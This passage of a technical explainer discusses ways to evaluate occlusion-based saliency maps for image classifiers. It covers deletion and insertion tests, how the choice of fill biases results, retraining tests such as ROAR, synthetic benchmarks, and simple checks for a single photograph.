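Agarwal and Nguyen also used a saliency metric that needs no hand-drawn boxes. It cuts out the smallest rectangle around the hot region, enlarges it to full size and runs the classifier on it. If a is the rectangle's share of the picture and p is the probability of the class for the enlarged crop, the score is

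log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

Lower scores are better. A crop covering a quarter of the picture with a probability of 0.8 scores −1.16, while the whole picture with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11. The inpainted patch had lower scores than the gray one on both ImageNet and Places365. This test needs no fill, but an ear enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels is also unlike most training photographs. One rectangle also can't isolate two cues at opposite ends of the picture.

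### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test uses the network's own response:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest value in the map to the lowest.
2. Replace the highest-ranked batch with a fill and run the classifier.
3. Replace the next batch as well, and continue until nothing of the picture is left.
4. Plot the class probability against the share of pixels replaced, and measure the area under the curve.

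If the map highlights the pixels that matter, the probability falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. Agarwal and Nguyen replaced 1,792 pixels at a time, so a 224 by 224 pixel image takes 28 steps.

| Photographs | Random maps | Gray patch | Inpainted patch | LIME, gray | LIME, inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.2083 | 0.1996 | 0.1769 | 0.1355 | 0.1171 |
| Places365 | 0.2151 | 0.2560 | 0.1944 | 0.1919 | 0.1582 |

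On ImageNet, the gray patch did only 4% better than random maps, and on the scenes in Places365 it did 19% worse. The inpainted patch did 15% better than random maps on ImageNet and 10% better on Places365. The gray patch may have done poorly on scenes because the evidence for a class such as "kitchen" is spread over the whole photograph, so no single patch hides much of it and side effects of the gray square have more influence on the ranking.

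Random maps are also a surprisingly strong baseline. Removing pixels in random order scatters gray specks over the whole photograph and spoils the texture everywhere, whereas following a map with one hot region leaves the rest of the picture intact for many steps. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses random maps to demonstrate this flaw, with both zeros and noise as fills. It attributes the falling score partly to the loss of information in the removed pixels and partly to their isolation, which makes the picture unlike the training data.

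So a steep curve can have the wrong cause. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) ran the test with a simple inpainting algorithm as the fill. Integrated Gradients produced by far the steepest fall at first, but its curve then levelled off. The review connects this with adversarial examples, in which small, well-chosen changes to the input disproportionately affect a network's output, and notes that occlusion did not encounter them.

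The insertion test starts with a picture that consists only of the fill and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. It measures the same kind of area as the deletion test, but here a large area is good. It uses the same pictures as a test that removes the *least* important pixels first, in the opposite order.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50 with a range of fills. The choice of fill changed the ranking of the methods a great deal in the deletion test and much less in the insertion test. However, they found an explanation for the insertion test's stability that weakens the case for preferring it.

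Researchers measured how far each altered picture was from the training distribution by comparing the network's internal features for it with those of the closest known example. About 80% of the insertion score came from pictures that were far out of distribution, while 80% of the deletion score came from pictures that were still fairly normal. A map does well in the insertion test if it brings the picture out of its strange initial state in a few steps, which may have little to do with how the network classifies the complete photograph.

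The initial state, a picture that contains only the fill, isn't neutral either. It should give nearly equal logits for all classes, but with most of the fills Picard and colleagues examined, the network confidently predicted some class.

### When the test shares the map's fill

The deletion test has to replace the removed pixels with something, so it has all the same problems as the patch. In the killer whale example, a map made with a black patch gives the whale's black side a value of zero. A deletion test that paints pixels black removes that side last, and the score doesn't change because those pixels were already black. The test would seem to confirm that the black side is unimportant for any network.

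The four-pixel picture from the earlier section shows how far this can go. The picture was (0, 0, 1, 1) and the score was x₃ + x₄ − 2x₁ − 2x₂. The map made with black ranks the two white pixels first, and the map made with white ranks the two black pixels first. Deleting one pixel at a time gives five scores, including the original 2. For the black-fill map they are 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 if the test also uses black and 2, 2, 2, 0, −2 if it uses white. The averages for both maps are:

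| | Deletion with black | Deletion with white |
|---|---|---|
| Map made with black | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Map made with white | 1.4 | −0.8 |

Lower is better, so each map wins when the test uses its own fill.

Picard and colleagues prove a general version for linear models, where the score is Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. Setting pixel i to zero lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ, which is also the value that single-pixel occlusion with a zero fill assigns to that pixel. No other ranking can therefore lower the score faster than occlusion's. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel, the average change is wᵢ/2, whatever the pixel's value. A plain gradient map then performs best, because the best order depends only on the weights, which are what the map shows.

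Agarwal and Nguyen's deletion test replaced pixels with zeros, as the gray patch did, which should have favored the gray patch. The inpainted patch still did better, which makes the result more convincing than if the test had filled pixels by inpainting.

Afshar and colleagues used a generated fill for the test itself. They sorted the pixels of each heatmap into five levels of importance and had their diffusion model repaint the most important level with normal tissue. They then repainted the next level in the resulting image, and continued through all but the least important level, recording the probability of a tumour after each step. They report that the test predicted how well an explanation method performs with 71% precision, up from 42% with the usual fills. But a sliding patch that used the same diffusion model would again share its fill with the test. If the model left a metal marker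 in place, neither the map nor the test would reveal the marker's effect.

Maps can also be tested without a fill. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) uses adversarial perturbations to check the regions that a map marks as important, and covers 16 attribution methods and 15 combinations of dataset and network. This avoids leaving gray holes in the image, but adversarial changes are usually tiny, so the test measures a network's sensitivity to small changes more than its response to losing a whole feature, such as a dog's face.

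### Fills that are supposed to be neutral

A fill that carries no information for the network might avoid the problem. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, tested five candidates on ResNet-50: black, mid-gray, white, the colour that becomes zero after preprocessing, and a blurred copy of the photograph. The three, who worked at Volkswagen, mention car makers that need to check suppliers' classifiers without access to the weights.

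The researchers made the maps with RISE, which covers random parts of the picture, so they first had to separate the effect of the fill from the effect of chance. They ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 photographs, using 32,768 random masks per run instead of the usual 8,000. The three maps agreed closely for only 389 photographs. The researchers then compared the fills on photographs whose maps agreed, using 16,384 masks per map.

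The maps still changed with the fill. In a photograph of a group, the map highlighted more people with one fill than with another. In a photograph of a bird, it highlighted the left wing with one fill and the feet with another. RISE covers about half the picture at a time, so maps made with a small sliding patch may depend less on the fill. A sliding patch also avoids the convergence problem because it uses no random masks.

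Brunke and colleagues chose the blur because it brought the probability of the original class close to zero. The same blur (σ = 10) left some of Agarwal and Nguyen's photographs easy to recognise, so whether it is neutral can depend on the photograph. The choice between neutral fills can also change the map, since *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* notes that different baselines can give very different attributions even when each is neutral for the network.

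Brunke and colleagues also varied the fill in tests that remove the most or the least important pixels first, one pixel at a time, which takes 50,176 runs per curve. They conclude that neither test is robust, because the fill affects the scores as well as the maps. RISE's inventors recommended gray for deletion and blur for insertion, but Brunke and colleagues' measurements didn't support that choice.

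Averages over many pictures can hide differences that the baseline colour makes to individual maps. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) gives deletion scores for Integrated Gradients with twelve baselines. On ResNet-101, the five flat baselines, which include all zeros and all ones, scored between 0.3254 and 0.3276. These scores are close even though, with each baseline, the method gives no attribution to the pixels that match it.

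### Separating the test from the fill

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how often a change of fill changes the *ranking* of attribution methods. They built 40 versions of the deletion test from five fills, four numbers of superpixels (from 25 to 5,000) and two differently trained ResNet-50s. The fills were:

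- the average colour of the dataset
- content from a random training picture
- a single colour taken from the picture itself
- a classical inpainting algorithm, which extends the surrounding pixels
- a diffusion model

On 100 ImageNet photographs, the 40 versions of the test produced 17 different rankings when the most important regions were removed first and 23 when the least important were removed first. In one comparison of three methods, with the most important regions removed first, Integrated Gradients ranked highest with a fill from training pictures and lowest with one from the diffusion model. Blücher and colleagues point out that anyone could make a favourite method win by choosing the right version. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* demonstrates this on several datasets and proposes ranking the methods across many settings as a defence.

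Blücher and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to how badly a fill damages the picture in general. Let R be the area under the curve when regions disappear in random order, M the area when the most important go first, and L the area when the least important go first. A harsh fill makes R small, which leaves M little room to be any smaller. They therefore add the two improvements over random order:

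(R − M) + (L − R) = L − M

Adding R − M to L − R cancels R and leaves L − M, which Blücher and colleagues call the symmetric relevance gain. Suppose a gentle fill gives R = 0.60, M = 0.40 and L = 0.75, and a harsh one gives R = 0.20, M = 0.10 and L = 0.45. R − M is 0.20 for the gentle fill and 0.10 for the harsh one, but L − M is 0.35 for both.

With this measure, the 40 versions produced only 7 different rankings, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods near the bottom. For layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the class score backwards through the layers, the variance across the versions was 0.0110 and 0.0128 with the one-sided measures and 0.0005 with this one. Picard and colleagues later tried more attribution methods and more fills, and found that L − M doesn't remove the disagreement entirely.

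R is also useful for comparing fills. Changing the fill typically changed R by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for changing the number of superpixels, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the regions. The R values also support the suspicion that training with augmentations makes a network less sensitive to patches. The ResNet-50 with the more elaborate training often still assigned high confidence to the correct class when flat colour covered much of the picture, while the standard ResNet-50 didn't.

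The diffusion model had the highest R, and Blücher and colleagues take a high R as a sign that the fill is reliable. But R would also be high if the diffusion model painted the missing dog back in, so R can't be used to distinguish a harmless fill from one that hides nothing.

In the final comparison, with 25 superpixels and classical inpainting as the test's fill, covering one superpixel at a time did fairly well, scoring 0.33. Plain gradients scored 0.25, Integrated Gradients 0.23, layer-wise relevance propagation 0.35 and Shapley values 0.47. The test may favour Shapley values because it hides many regions together, and Shapley values average over pictures with many regions hidden. Sensitivity-n gave a similar result, as single-pixel occlusion became less accurate when more pixels were hidden together.

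The same experiment shows how much the circularity affects scores. Blücher and colleagues made Shapley maps with four fills and tested each map with all four. The matching map, made with the same fill as the test, scored best in three tests and came second by 0.0015 in the fourth. When the test used classical inpainting, the matching map scored 0.47 and the map made with the average colour scored 0.40. Sharing the fill therefore raised the score by up to 0.07, which is a lot when methods are close. But even the mismatched map ranked ahead of every other method in the comparison, so the fill didn't fully determine the results.

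### Retraining after removal

ROAR, the retraining test mentioned earlier, tries to make the altered pictures normal for the network:

1. Make a map for every training and test picture.
2. In every picture, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with a flat colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered pictures and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat this for other shares and for random rankings.

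If accuracy falls further than with random rankings, the areas removed using the map probably contained useful information. The gray areas are not an unfamiliar kind of input for the new network, because it was trained on images that contain them.

However, as with training on masked pictures, the new network can learn cues that the old one ignored. Its accuracy then hardly falls, so a correct map looks useless. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) objects that removal tests assume a unique set of important features whose removal lowers accuracy.

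The shape of the hole can also reveal the class. If the map removes a dog-shaped region from every photograph of a dog, the new network can learn to recognise dog-shaped holes. The shape becomes clearer as the map follows the dog more closely.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* notes that evaluation can require a prohibitive amount of computation, and occlusion adds to it. Mapping ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs with 441 patch positions takes about 573 million runs of the classifier, or nearly a week at 1,000 pictures a second. With 4,356 positions, it takes more than two months. Comparing four fills at five removal shares, with three runs each, then requires training 60 new networks.

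A design that needs less computation trains one network on pictures with a single random patch missing, then measures how well a map's values match the score drops when each patch is removed. This suits gradient maps, but an occlusion map made with the same patches consists of those score drops, so it always matches them perfectly.

### Data with a known answer

Researchers can also test maps on images they build themselves, in which they control the deciding feature. FunnyBirds, a dataset by Hesse and colleagues, consists of artificial birds whose parts can be removed one by one. Researchers can measure a part's effect by comparing the network's output with and without it, then compare that effect with the map. Because a program draws the birds, it can also draw what lies behind a missing wing, so researchers don't have to choose a fill. The measured effect of a part can still be zero when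 another part supplies the same evidence.

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* introduces BAM, a dataset that combines objects with scenes, so that one network can learn to name the object and another the scene in the same pictures. The object should matter more to the first network than to the second. A good attribution method should show this difference, which can be tested without knowing exactly how much the object matters to either network.

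Planting a marker in the training pictures is a particularly direct way to test occlusion fills. The tester adds a small coloured square to every training picture of one class, trains a network and then moves the square to pictures of other classes. If the predictions follow the square, the network relies on it, and the map should show high sensitivity there. This check has to come before judging the map, since the network may have ignored the square. Repeating the test with black, gray and white squares shows which fills miss which markers. For example, a black patch should miss a black square on a black background.

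Maps can be tested on a mosaic of four photographs without any new training. If one tile shows a dog and the others show a car, a boat and a cup, most of the heat in the map for "dog" should fall on the dog's tile. However, a mosaic is unlike ordinary photographs, and the other tiles may contain something that raises the network's score for "dog".

All these pictures are simpler than real photographs, so a method that works on them may not work elsewhere. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* argues that such tests are still useful because a method that fails an easy one will probably fail harder ones too.

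One can also test a map by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and making a new map each time. Picard and colleagues describe this as the original sanity check for attribution methods. A map that stays the same can't depend on what the network has learned. For superpixel maps, it's better to compare the values than the pictures, because the segment outlines stay the same whatever the weights.

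### Checks on a single photograph

A user who has one photograph and one classifier can't run most of these tests, but three simple checks catch many of the problems.

One way to test the fill is to make the map once with a black square and once with a white one, then compare the hottest tenth of the positions. With 441 positions, that is 44 in each map, and two unrelated rankings would share about 4 on average. If the maps share 30, the result probably doesn't depend much on the colour. Areas that are hot in only one map need a closer look, because one fill may match the photograph there or the other may disturb the network. Even close agreement doesn't rule out an effect of the patch itself, since both squares add the same four edges.

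One test is to repeat the map with a different patch size. Increasing the patch from 45 to 47 pixels should leave the map almost the same, so a clear change in the pattern is a warning sign. Increasing it from 29 to 53 pixels will change how far the score drops, but the main peak should usually stay on the same part of the object. If a hot spot appears only with the large patch, the region may contain several redundant cues, or the large square itself may be disturbing the network.

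One test places the patch at about 20 background positions that don't touch the object and records how much the score drops at each. Suppose a gray patch on the lawn around a dog produces drops from 0 to 0.08. A drop of 0.07 over the dog's collar then means little, while a drop of 0.45 over its face stands out. The network may be using the background, so it helps to repeat the test with a patch of grass copied from elsewhere in the photograph. If gray lowers the score and copied grass doesn't, the gray is probably causing the drop.

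Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attribution methods. They mainly argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, so a heatmap should appear with the assumptions behind it. They group these assumptions into five choices, three of which apply directly to occlusion. The value function defines what it means for a region to be absent, the reference is the fill, and the perturbation distribution covers the size, shape and positions of the patch. The other two, a path from the baseline to the picture and a rule for passing the score back through the layers, belong to methods such as Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation.

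Most of this fits in an occlusion map's caption, as in this invented example: "The map shows drops in ResNet-50's probability for 'Pomeranian', which was 0.87 with nothing covered. We painted a gray 45-pixel square before rescaling, used a stride of 9, and averaged overlapping drops. Black and white squares gave the same main peak. Covering parts of the lawn lowered the probability by at most 0.06."
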